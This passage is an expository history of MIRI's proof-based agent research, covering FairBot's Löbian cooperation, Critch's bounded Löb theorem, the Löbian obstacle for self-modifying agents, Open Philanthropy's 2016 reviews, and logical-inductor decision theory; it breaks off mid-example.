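The best-known result of the proof-based programme came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers two programs that receive each other's source code and then play the game once. The programs no longer have to be identical.

Earlier writers had found a program that cooperates in this setting. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they match, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a version of itself written in another language. A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that both do this will simulate each other without end.

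FairBot searches for a proof instead:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both will defect.

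Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if PA proves C, so PA proves "if C is provable in PA, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA proves C. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

This version of the argument relies on the two programs being the same, but Barasz and colleagues give another that does not. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

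1. From the two programs' code, PA proves that if B is provable then A is true, and that if A is provable then B is true.
2. Suppose that PA proves "A and B". It then also proves A and B separately.
3. By step 1, both A and B are true.
4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. The result depends on what the program does by default. By the same argument, a program that defected if it found a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperated otherwise, would defect against its copy. The agent in the five-and-ten problem also took the $5 because of Löb's theorem. In both cases, a sentence becomes true because a program acts on a proof of it, and whether this is good depends on the sentence.

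Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different formal systems. If one searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both systems contain PA and that is enough for the argument.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether this result means that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet", because real agents rarely exchange reliable copies of their source code. They also define their agents as formulas of arithmetic, which a computer cannot run. They say that versions with a limit on proof length would behave the same way, because bounded forms of Löb's theorem exist, but they don't work out the limits.

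### Critch's limit on proof length

Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, made this his main complaint about the paper. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, he objects that the paper's agents are not algorithms, and explains why one can't just add a limit and apply Löb's theorem as before. From the code of a limited FairBot, PA can show that the program will cooperate if there is a *short* proof that it will. Löb's theorem requires PA to show that the program will cooperate if there is *any* proof, which doesn't follow from the code because the program never checks proofs longer than its limit.

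Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for this case. He limits FairBot's search to proofs of at most *k* characters. Counting characters is stricter than counting lines, since a single line could be too long for any computer to store.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the formal system:

- It can represent every computable function, as PA can.
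- It can write a number *k* in roughly log *k* symbols, as binary notation does. The traditional notation of PA writes 5 as a zero preceded by five copies of a symbol for "successor", so large numbers would take up far too much space.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long expression only once.

The result also depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to verify it. If a statement has a proof of *k* characters, the system can prove that such a proof exists with a second proof of length E(*k*). Critch expects E(*k*) to grow in proportion to *k* for realistic theorem provers, and the theorem is easiest to state on that assumption.

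Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be a limit on proof length that grows faster than log *k*. Suppose the system proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

To prove this, Critch constructs a sentence S(*k*) that refers to itself: "if S(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)". The limit *g*(*k*) grows faster than log *k* but more slowly than *f*(*k*). The argument then runs as follows, for large *k*:

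1. Suppose S(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters. The system can verify that proof, so it can also prove that S(*k*) has one.
2. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of *p*(*k*), which still fits within *f*(*k*) characters.
3. By the theorem's premise, *p*(*k*) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. This is what S(*k*) states, so the system has now proved S(*k*) for all large *k* at once, in a single proof of fixed length.
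5. To turn this into a proof of S(*k*) for one particular *k*, the system only has to write in the value of *k*, which adds about log *k* characters. The result is shorter than *g*(*k*), so S(*k*) has the short proof that step 1 supposed, and *p*(*k*) follows.

For FairBot, *p*(*k*) is "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy", and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The premise holds because FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit. Two such FairBots therefore cooperate if *k* is large enough. If *k* is very small, they find no proof and both defect. Critch reports that he had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

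The two programs can also have different limits. Each program then adds an allowance for the length of its opponent's code, and this allowance must grow slightly faster than the length itself. If each program is sure to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, both cooperate as long as their limits exceed some threshold.

Suppose the two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. A causal decision theorist might object that one of them could still do better by printing "defect" and collecting 3, since what it prints has no effect on the other. Critch replies that no program can get this outcome against FairBot, because a program that was going to print "defect" would have different code, and FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates.

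Critch's theorem had some precedent. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch mentions earlier work by the logician Pavel Pudlák and some posts on LessWrong. But Critch gave the full argument for programs that read each other's code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a version published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

The result shows that FairBot's cooperation does not depend on infinite search, but it doesn't make FairBot practical. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists without giving its value, and Critch's example of a large limit is 10^100 characters. Even with a two-symbol alphabet and a limit of 1,000 characters, a program that tried every string would have more than 10^300 candidates to check. A cleverer prover might do much better, since the proof it needs is short compared with the limit. A limit also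 doesn't prevent spurious proofs, since the agent that took the $5 in the five-and-ten problem already had a limit.

### A bet on a distant digit

Suppose an agent can either take a sure 5 or accept a bet that pays nothing if a certain digit of pi is 7 and 10 otherwise. The digit is too far along for the agent to compute before it has to choose. Someone with no reason to favour any digit would give 7 one chance in ten, value the bet at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and accept it.

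A proof-based agent with a limited search takes the 5. It first looks for a proof that some action leads to 10, the best outcome. It finds none for the bet, because such a proof would have to establish that the digit is not a 7. It then looks for a proof that some action leads to 5, finds one for the sure payment, and stops. It ignores the odds, so it would also take the 5 if the bet lost only when a hundred remote digits in a row were all 7s, and it would still refuse the bet if the sure payment were 1.

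The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* does no better with a limited search. It needs a provable payoff for every action, and if one is missing, it is instructed to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A reader suggested counting any unprovable payoff as 0, arguing that no value is privileged and the possibilities average out. Slepnev agreed that this variation would work but was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a universe where some payoffs had no proof. His discomfort seems justified here, since the suggestion values the bet at 0 instead of 9 and the agent again takes the 5.

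An agent with a halting oracle avoids this difficulty. PA can prove the value of any digit of pi by calculation, so an agent with unlimited search accepts the bet exactly when it would win. The search limit that makes the agent a runnable program also prevents it from finding the proof. A higher limit would let the agent prove the value of this digit, but the same problem would arise for a bet on a more distant one.

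### Proofs about expected payoffs

Perhaps the agent is looking for the wrong proof, since it only needs to know what the bet is worth on average. One could put expected payoffs on the list of outcomes and let the agent search for a proof of "if I accept the bet, my expected payoff is at least 9".

This works for a bet on a ten-sided die if the description of the world states that each face has a probability of one tenth. PA can then prove in a few lines of arithmetic that the expected payoff is 9. Soares and Fallenstein had named random environments as a weakness of their procedure, and this reply largely addresses that weakness where the world's description includes the odds. They had expected more trouble because they thought that an agent maximising expected payoff would have to use probabilities conditional on its own action, which threatened to bring back the difficulties of evidential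 decision theory. An agent that uses only provable implications avoids those conditional probabilities, but it still faces the question of what an implication about an untaken action is worth.

The definition of pi contains nothing like the odds on the die. The digit is either a 7 or not, so PA could only derive an expected payoff of 0 or 10 for the bet, and proving which is correct requires the calculation that the agent lacks the resources to run. Mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. If they did, the theorem would describe frequencies over the whole expansion, and the agent would still need a reason to apply them to this digit. The probability of one tenth describes the agent's uncertainty about the digit, which PA has no axioms about.

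A designer could add an assumption that any digit too remote to compute counts as the roll of a ten-sided die. The agent could then prove that the bet is worth 9, but only because the designer had already estimated the odds. The designer would also need an assumption for every other kind of statement. If the bet were on whether some very long number is prime, then each small factor that the agent ruled out should make it more confident that the number is prime, although none of these steps would settle the payoff. A general method for making and revising such estimates is a theory of logical uncertainty, and proofs about expected payoffs presuppose one. (A logical inductor, a method of this kind that researchers at MIRI published in 2016, would come to give the 7 a probability of about one tenth.)

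### When other agents search for proofs too

For some actions, Peano Arithmetic (PA) contains no proof of what the payoff would be, however long the agent searches. Soares and Fallenstein expected this to happen when other agents use proof search to predict the agent's actions.

PA cannot prove how FairBot responds to DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that it contains no proof of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". An inconsistent system proves everything, including that statement, so PA would in effect be proving its own consistency, which Löb's theorem rules out. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 5 and a bet that pays 10 if FairBot defects against DefectBot and nothing otherwise. Anyone who trusts PA takes the bet, but a proof-based agent that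 reasons in PA takes the 5, even with a halting oracle.

Barasz and colleagues had to deal with this when they tried to improve on FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot scores 2 against CooperateBot and could have scored 3 by defecting. They answer those who find FairBot's behaviour decent with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse and did not, so it could be described as having cooperated, but nobody thinks the person should repay it by going out and infecting friends.

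PrudentBot, an improved agent, cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both conditions, it would not cooperate even with itself.

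But PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either. Adding its consistency as an axiom gives PA+2, and repeating this step never produces a system strong enough for every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents, one for each number K, that cooperate only if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. A proof that such an agent cooperates would also prove that PA+K is consistent, so neither PA+K nor any weaker system in the series can prove it. If an agent defects against DefectBot and bases its choices only on what is provable about its opponents, there is some K above which it fails to reach mutual cooperation with any member of the family.

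If all the agents have limited searches, these facts become provable in principle. PA can check every candidate proof that a limited FairBot considers and confirm that none shows DefectBot cooperating. But a proof that does this directly is enormous, and an agent relying on it would need a far larger limit than FairBot's. Two agents trying to predict each other cannot both have the larger limit. Much as with the digit of pi, the agent with the smaller limit needs a fact that is settled and provable, but the proof is too long for it to find. In the discussion of his oracle agent, Slepnev remarked that actions without provable payoffs often arise in games between players in asymmetrical positions, and that he did not have a good solution for them.

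Critch's theorem therefore resolves the objection about unlimited computation, at least in principle, because a proof-based agent can be a program that halts, and FairBot still cooperates when its proof search is limited. The problem of missing proofs remains, and limiting the search makes it worse, because the agent can no longer settle many statements that an oracle could. Barasz and colleagues list several open problems at the end of their paper, including what would happen if agents used probabilistic reasoning instead of provability logic. They expected this to introduce all the complexities of bargaining, along with some new ones, because agents could then choose their moves at random.

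## The objection that real AI systems would not reason by proof

Two FairBots cooperate because each can reason about another program that searches for proofs. An agent that can rewrite its own code has to do the same before it installs a new version of itself, but in this case Löb's theorem hinders the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013, and researchers came to call it the Löbian obstacle. Critics doubted that a capable AI system would ever reason in a way that made the obstacle matter, which was a broader objection than the ones about search limits and missing proofs.

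### Approving a successor

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, discusses the example of an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Suppose the system performs an action only if PA proves that the action is safe for the file, and it is considering installing a faster version of itself that follows the same rule. Installing the new version is also an action, so the system needs a proof that the installation is safe.

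1. The old version has to prove in PA that no action of the new version will overwrite the file.
2. From the new version's code, PA proves that the new version takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe.
3. To complete the argument, PA would have to prove, for each action the new version might take, "if PA proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a sentence only if it also proves that the action is safe.

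The old version therefore needs its own safety proof for every action the new version might take. This defeats the purpose of the upgrade, since the new version will face situations that the old one never analysed. The same argument applies to an agent that isn't upgraded. It can't prove that its own future decisions will be safe, so it can't justify leaving itself switched on.

In general, according to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent can trust only agents whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. If an agent uses PA with added axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses PA. But that successor can approve only agents that use a still weaker system. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this sequence of weaker systems in a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL). Their system assumes that *n* extremely large infinite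 sets exist, one inside another. This supports *n* generations of successors, each with one fewer set than the last.

According to *A Simple Model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest of the other repairs make the agent's reasoning inconsistent, while weaker ones can let it put off a job indefinitely because it always trusts its successors to do the job.

A reasoner that uses probabilities can avoid this obstacle, because Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced by "very probable". Under the probabilistic version of the theorem, if a system that can reason about its own probabilities proves "if I give P at least 90%, then P", it would also prove P. Let P be "0 = 1". The system can disprove this, so it can also prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability close to zero. It can therefore disprove "I give 0 = 1 at least 90%", and by the principle of explosion it proves "if I give 0 = 1 at least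 90%, then 0 = 1". The theorem would then require it to prove 0 = 1, which it has already disproved. The same argument doesn't work in Peano arithmetic, which cannot prove that it doesn't prove 0 = 1.

The standard proof of Löb's theorem breaks down for a probabilistic reasoner because it has only approximate information about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability of 90%, it can be nearly certain that the probability is at least 89.9%, or 89.99%, but the proof needs the exact figure. Two identical such reasoners could trust each other to within any margin of error, however small.

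*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes this as the foremost proposed escape. In 2013, however, nobody had a reasoner of this kind that a computer could run. Paul Christiano had developed a theory in which suitable probabilities exist, and Yudkowsky announced it in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. He cautioned that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

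### Heuristic reasoners

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It found MIRI's work hard to judge, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and recruited twelve reviewers. Eight were outside experts (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). The other four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

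In 2016, Open Philanthropy published *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda*. One of the papers was Fallenstein and Kumar's. The other two, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, were about logical uncertainty.

Both advisers who reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper doubted that the Löbian obstacle would be a problem for real systems. One expected capable agents to be heuristic reasoners, which "use logic when useful" but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems. This adviser thought a theorem-proving AI would probably take much longer to develop, and that even then there would be easier ways around the obstacle. A designer could add enough axioms for any finite number of successors, or let the system improve one component at a time.

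The other adviser thought the obstacle would probably not affect a probabilistic reasoner that judged its own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. In this adviser's view, developers would probably have to rely on systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". But the adviser rated the work about as promising as other proposals in AI safety, and thought anyone who considered the matter settled had probably not engaged seriously with the argument for the research. The external reviewer was more enthusiastic. Nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and the reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

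Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, agreed with the forecast in his replies that September, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He wrote that practical advanced systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based" and need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. But he expected any general AI to face questions that it lacked the time to settle by deduction, including questions about what programs do. Logic is mathematicians' main tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI would gladly use better tools when they existed, and its research on logical uncertainty was an attempt to make some.

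Soares also rejected the two easier ways around the obstacle. MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it didn't help. Adding a large finite stock of axioms would work for someone who wanted to run an arithmetical agent, but nobody at MIRI wanted to run one. Soares regarded the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and working around the obstacle would not fill that gap.

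His main reply to the point about heuristics was that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work. He added that diagonalisation is not specific to logic. Diagonalisation means constructing a sentence or program that refers to a reasoner's own verdict and contradicts it. The sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability" does this to a probabilistic reasoner. The sentence is true if the reasoner gives it 49%, which is then too low, and false if the reasoner gives it 99%, which is then too high.

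This reply shows that using heuristics doesn't by itself make the theory irrelevant, but it applies only where the heuristics approximate the method that fails. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead approximates a search of the whole game, so a flaw in the idea of searching would also affect the program. The advisers doubted that anyone would build systems that approximate a theorem prover in this way. If they were right, a flaw in proof-based agents matters for real systems only to the extent that it comes from self-reference in general. Some of the Löbian obstacle evidently came from insisting on proof, since a reasoner that required only high probability could avoid it.

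Soares conceded much of this. He agreed with the second adviser that similar problems would probably not arise for principled probabilistic reasoning, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He saw MIRI's task as turning that intuition into mathematics, and cited recent progress in a forthcoming paper on logical induction. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of system people built first.

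### Self-trust without axioms

Christiano had made a longer case against treating self-improvement as a special problem, and the second adviser cited it. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post from his blog on AI control that is available on Arbital, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do. The value of building a particular successor is just another quantity to estimate, so the agent will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it and will judge the successor on its merits. People have no axiom that guarantees their own reliability either. They trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because they have observed how often they are right.

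He applies the same approach to the paradoxical sentence above. A person who learns that they give the sentence a 49% probability can treat this as new evidence and change their mind, as they might after hearing a well-informed friend's opinion. On this view, a reasoner's past judgements are evidence that later evidence can override, and the reasoner doesn't have to believe whatever it has concluded.

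One could object that a self-improving system would change itself so many times that it would need near certainty about every change. Christiano expects only tens of changes to matter, not billions. He reasons that ten successive improvements of 30% would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and that by then its ability to design AI would have grown so much that the earlier work was obsolete. Earlier versions could also monitor their successors, and an AI with human-level judgement could take over the remaining research on reliability.

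The argument assumes that an agent can already make good estimates about programs as complicated as itself, and how it could do so is a large part of what MIRI wanted to explain. Christiano accepted that nobody understood how a reasoner learns that a source is trustworthy, or how the output of its own reasoning can serve as evidence. But he thought these were questions about logical uncertainty, and expected them to require quite different techniques from those used to justify an agent's decision to build successors. His post therefore gave researchers who shared MIRI's concerns a reason to change their methods.

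### Guarantees in the limit

Replacing proofs with probabilities did not satisfy the reviewers who thought MIRI's work too remote from practical systems. *Inductive Coherence* presents an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements increasingly respect the logical relations between them as it runs for longer. The Open Philanthropy adviser who reviewed the paper wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably after limited computation, and a guarantee about what happens as running time grows without bound doesn't answer that question. The paper's standard allows an algorithm to be certain of something it hasn't proved, provided it would correct itself with more computing time. But a system that never detected some patterns could still be safe if it was suitably unsure about them.

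An external reviewer noted that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time. The reviewer also suspected that no procedure could determine how close an early estimate was to its final value, in which case someone who had to decide quickly would not know whether to rely on the estimate. A reviewer of the other paper on probability found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the original problem was a shortage of it.

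As an example of more useful research, the adviser cited work on Q-learning, a popular machine-learning algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action. Q-learning systematically overestimates those rewards. Once researchers understood this bias, they developed a corrected version, double Q-learning, which improved the performance of modern deep-learning systems. A similar bias in a reasoning system could make it overconfident.

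The adviser also suggested studying AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as if it were a theorem prover. AlphaGo estimates the probability that it will win from a given position, and these estimates should be consistent with one another. For example, if the program has a winning strategy from one position, its estimates should reflect that it also has one from any position where it can reach the first in one move. Researchers could study how this consistency changed as the program's search and training grew. The adviser expected this work to produce stronger results than MIRI's quite easily.

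Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was a good place to focus effort, but thought that machine-learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI would add more by working on problems they were likely to neglect. He also said that MIRI was starting from idealised theories and working towards more realistic ones, rather than looking for practical algorithms. One such theory was Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting any sequence that a computer could generate. These theories were uncomputable, and even so they did not explain how to reason about mathematical conjectures. By that standard, an algorithm that ran in doubly exponential time was progress, because a computer could at least run it in principle. He readily conceded that neither paper on probability was particularly compelling on its own, and said that MIRI was interested mainly in how difficult it had been to combine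 their methods.

Soares and Fallenstein had defended this order of work in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the moves in a game, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine explores all possible continuations and works backwards from the endings. No computer can explore every continuation, but chess programmers needed the idea to understand what their heuristics were approximating.

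The example supports idealised theory where practical programs later approximate the ideal, as chess programs did. The reviewers doubted that learned systems would approximate MIRI's theories in this way. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practical applications have often come before the theory that explains them, but argued that waiting for the theory was too dangerous for safety-critical systems.

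### The grant and the change of direction

Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also thought, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other work they could support. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

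Open Philanthropy still decided to give something, for several reasons. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had helped to draw attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals when few others were working on it, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's research might improve, because some MIRI researchers had begun to work on machine learning. Even the reduced sum was MIRI's largest grant yet, as MIRI (2016) announced. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recorded a further $3.75 million over three years.

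The reviews came too late to have started the move from proofs to probabilities. The 2014 agenda already listed logical uncertainty as one of four topics in the design of reliable agents, alongside decision theory, realistic models of the world, and "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. Four of the five results that MIRI submitted in 2016 concerned logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI presented in person because it had not yet written it up.

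The criticism did not surprise MIRI. Before the review, Soares gave a 45% chance that the advisers would rate the importance of *Inductive Coherence* to AI risk as bad, and a 55% chance that they would do the same for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

Soares also had a reason for studying probabilities that did not depend on what practical AI would look like. When an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, it has to compare cooperating with defecting. Soares thought that a general account of such logical counterfactuals would need a way to assign probabilities to both answers, and so would first require a theory of logical uncertainty. A reviewer had suggested instead that an account of counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty, but not the reverse. Even in Soares's view, probabilities were only part of the solution, because the agent would still need a decision theory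 to pick the right meaning of "if the agent takes that action".

The pressure for practical relevance is clearer in MIRI's machine-learning agenda, which addressed the complaint about remoteness much more directly than logical induction did. In May 2016, MIRI announced that it would spend a significant fraction of its research time on how to design safe systems descended from existing machine-learning methods. Open Philanthropy was not confident that MIRI would do well in this area, since only one recently hired researcher, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on machine-learning experience. But MIRI had announced this agenda, too, before the grant decision, so the reviews are better evidence of existing doubts than of what changed MIRI's mind.

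Criticism like Christiano's probably made proofs easier to give up, but it seems to have been a secondary cause. If MIRI's main aim had been to get closer to practical systems, logical induction would have been an odd choice, because it was another idealised theory open to the same objections about efficiency and guarantees in the limit. The researchers wanted a theory of logical uncertainty before the reviewers commented.

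The forecast that Soares shared with his critics has held up so far. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour changes that lead to higher scores on programming benchmarks. The researchers also found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement.

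## What went wrong when agents chose with a logical inductor

A logical inductor, the method for handling logical uncertainty that researchers at MIRI published in 2016, gives every statement in a formal language a probability and keeps revising it. It does so in such a way that no efficient betting strategy can profit without limit while risking only a bounded amount. If it kept giving low probabilities to statements that PA proves, for example, a strategy could profit again and again by betting on them. An agent that uses a logical inductor also needs a rule for turning the inductor's probabilities into actions. The natural rule comes from evidential decision theory. For each available action, the agent calculates its expected payoff given that it takes that action, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. MIRI researchers began studying such agents in early 2016, soon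 after they found the first logical inductors.

Choosing with a logical inductor worked less well than researchers had hoped. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) argued that an agent that chooses this way never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it cannot choose as if it had not yet learned some mathematical fact.

### Expecting something from an action with no probability

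The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this problem is especially hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so if it knows its own source code, it also knows what it will do.

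A logical inductor is not logically omniscient, so when the agent consults it, it has usually not yet computed which action the agent's code will return. Each action then has a nonzero probability, so the division is defined. People often suggest that this kind of uncertainty is all an agent needs, and that a real machine will always have some, because even if it knew its code perfectly, it would still be unsure about its hardware.

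Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake in the cases where it does. An estimate can also have a definite value and be a poor guide to action. Suppose an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path, and that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would make it insane and have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects disaster given that it goes right, so it keeps left. This estimate is accurate, because the agent really does go right only when it is damaged. But a working agent that always keeps left for this reason is making a mistake, because it has no idea what would happen if it went right while undamaged.

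### A bet that never pays out

Garrabrant showed that the same mistake can last for ever in the five-and-ten problem. He turned the single choice into an endless series, with one choice for each day *n* on which the inductor revises its probabilities. In his formulas, A_n is the agent's choice on day *n*, U_n is its payoff, and E_n is the expected value according to the inductor's probabilities that day:

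```
U_n = A_n / 10

A_n = 5     if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
      10    otherwise
```

The agent gets 0.5 for taking the 5 and 1 for taking the 10. With at least one logical inductor, it settles on the 5, so the desired result, that it eventually settles on the 10, cannot be proved for all logical inductors.

The inductor's probabilities are prices in a market where efficient betting programs, called traders, buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays 1 if its statement is true. Garrabrant supposes that a single trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition is false. To bet on B given A at a price of *p*, a trader buys one share in "A and B" and sells *p* shares in "A". The trader then gains 1 − *p* if both are true, loses *p* if only A is true, and breaks even if A is false.

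The rich trader uses these contracts to hold the expected payoff at about 0.5 given that the agent takes the 5, and at about 0 given that it takes the 10. The agent compares the two figures and takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may bet that the 10 would pay 1, but they have too little money to move the price, and their bets are void as well. (Garrabrant assumes that the day's choice and payoff become known in time for the next round. If they don't, the trader can use the same trick on a more widely spaced series of days.)

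PA easily proves that taking the 10 pays 1, so a logical inductor must become confident of this implication, but it can still give the agent a bad estimate of the payoff. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.001 to the agent taking the 10, and 0.00099 to the agent taking the 10 and getting 0. The statement "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 1" then has a probability of 0.99901, since it is false only in the second case. Yet the expected payoff given that the agent takes the 10 is only about 0.01. As the probability of taking the 10 shrinks towards zero, the inductor can become certain of the implication without ever correcting the conditional estimate.

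Garrabrant saw spurious proofs as another form of the same problem. A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post had already described an agent that lost money because it assigned a harmless-looking probability to an action it didn't take, and the inductor makes that worry precise. But the proof-based agent took the $5 because of Löb's theorem, while this agent takes the 5 because its own behaviour prevents an arbitrary early estimate from being corrected.

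This worst-case result shows that the definition of a logical inductor permits the failure, but not how often the failure would occur. One reader of the post asked whether the rich trader represented the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat, who had found the counterexample about proof lengths, replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to imagine an adversarial trader with enough money. He thought one could expect problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question.

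The same reader suggested that, before each decision, the designer could bring in well-funded traders to bet that every action has at least some small probability, which might drain the rich trader's wealth. Eisenstat didn't see how this could work, because the rich trader's contracts would still be void whenever the agent took the 5. Even if the market gave some probability to the agent taking the 10, the trader would lose money only if the agent sometimes did take it.

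### What an agent learns by exploring

Exploration makes the agent take every action now and then. Garrabrant adds two lines to the agent, where P_n is the inductor's probability on day *n* and ε is a small number such as 0.01:

```
A_n = 5     if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε
      10    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε
      5     if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
      10    otherwise
```

The new lines resemble the chicken rule. If the inductor assigns an action a probability below ε, the agent takes it. A trader could then profit by buying "the agent takes the 5" whenever its price was below ε, so the price cannot stay predictably below ε. As a result, the agent explores in a pattern that the inductor can't predict. The rich trader now loses money whenever the agent takes the 10, and the agent learns to take the 10 on all but about a fraction ε of the days.

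According to Demski and Garrabrant, exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. An agent that knew it wasn't exploring could treat its situation as different from exploration, and would have no reason to apply what it had learned while exploring. Exploration may be the only source of evidence about some actions, so the design has to force the agent to use that evidence.

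But exploration is dangerous when mistakes are serious. An agent that has a 1% chance of taking a ruinous action at each decision has about a 63% chance of taking it at least once in a hundred decisions. Garrabrant noted this danger for any agent that makes many different decisions, but thought there was a larger problem. The agent can now take an action either because it expects the action to have the best outcome or because the exploration rule applied. The action may have different consequences in each case, especially when something else is trying to predict the agent.

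His example changes only the payoff:

```
U_n = ( A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5) ) / 1000
```

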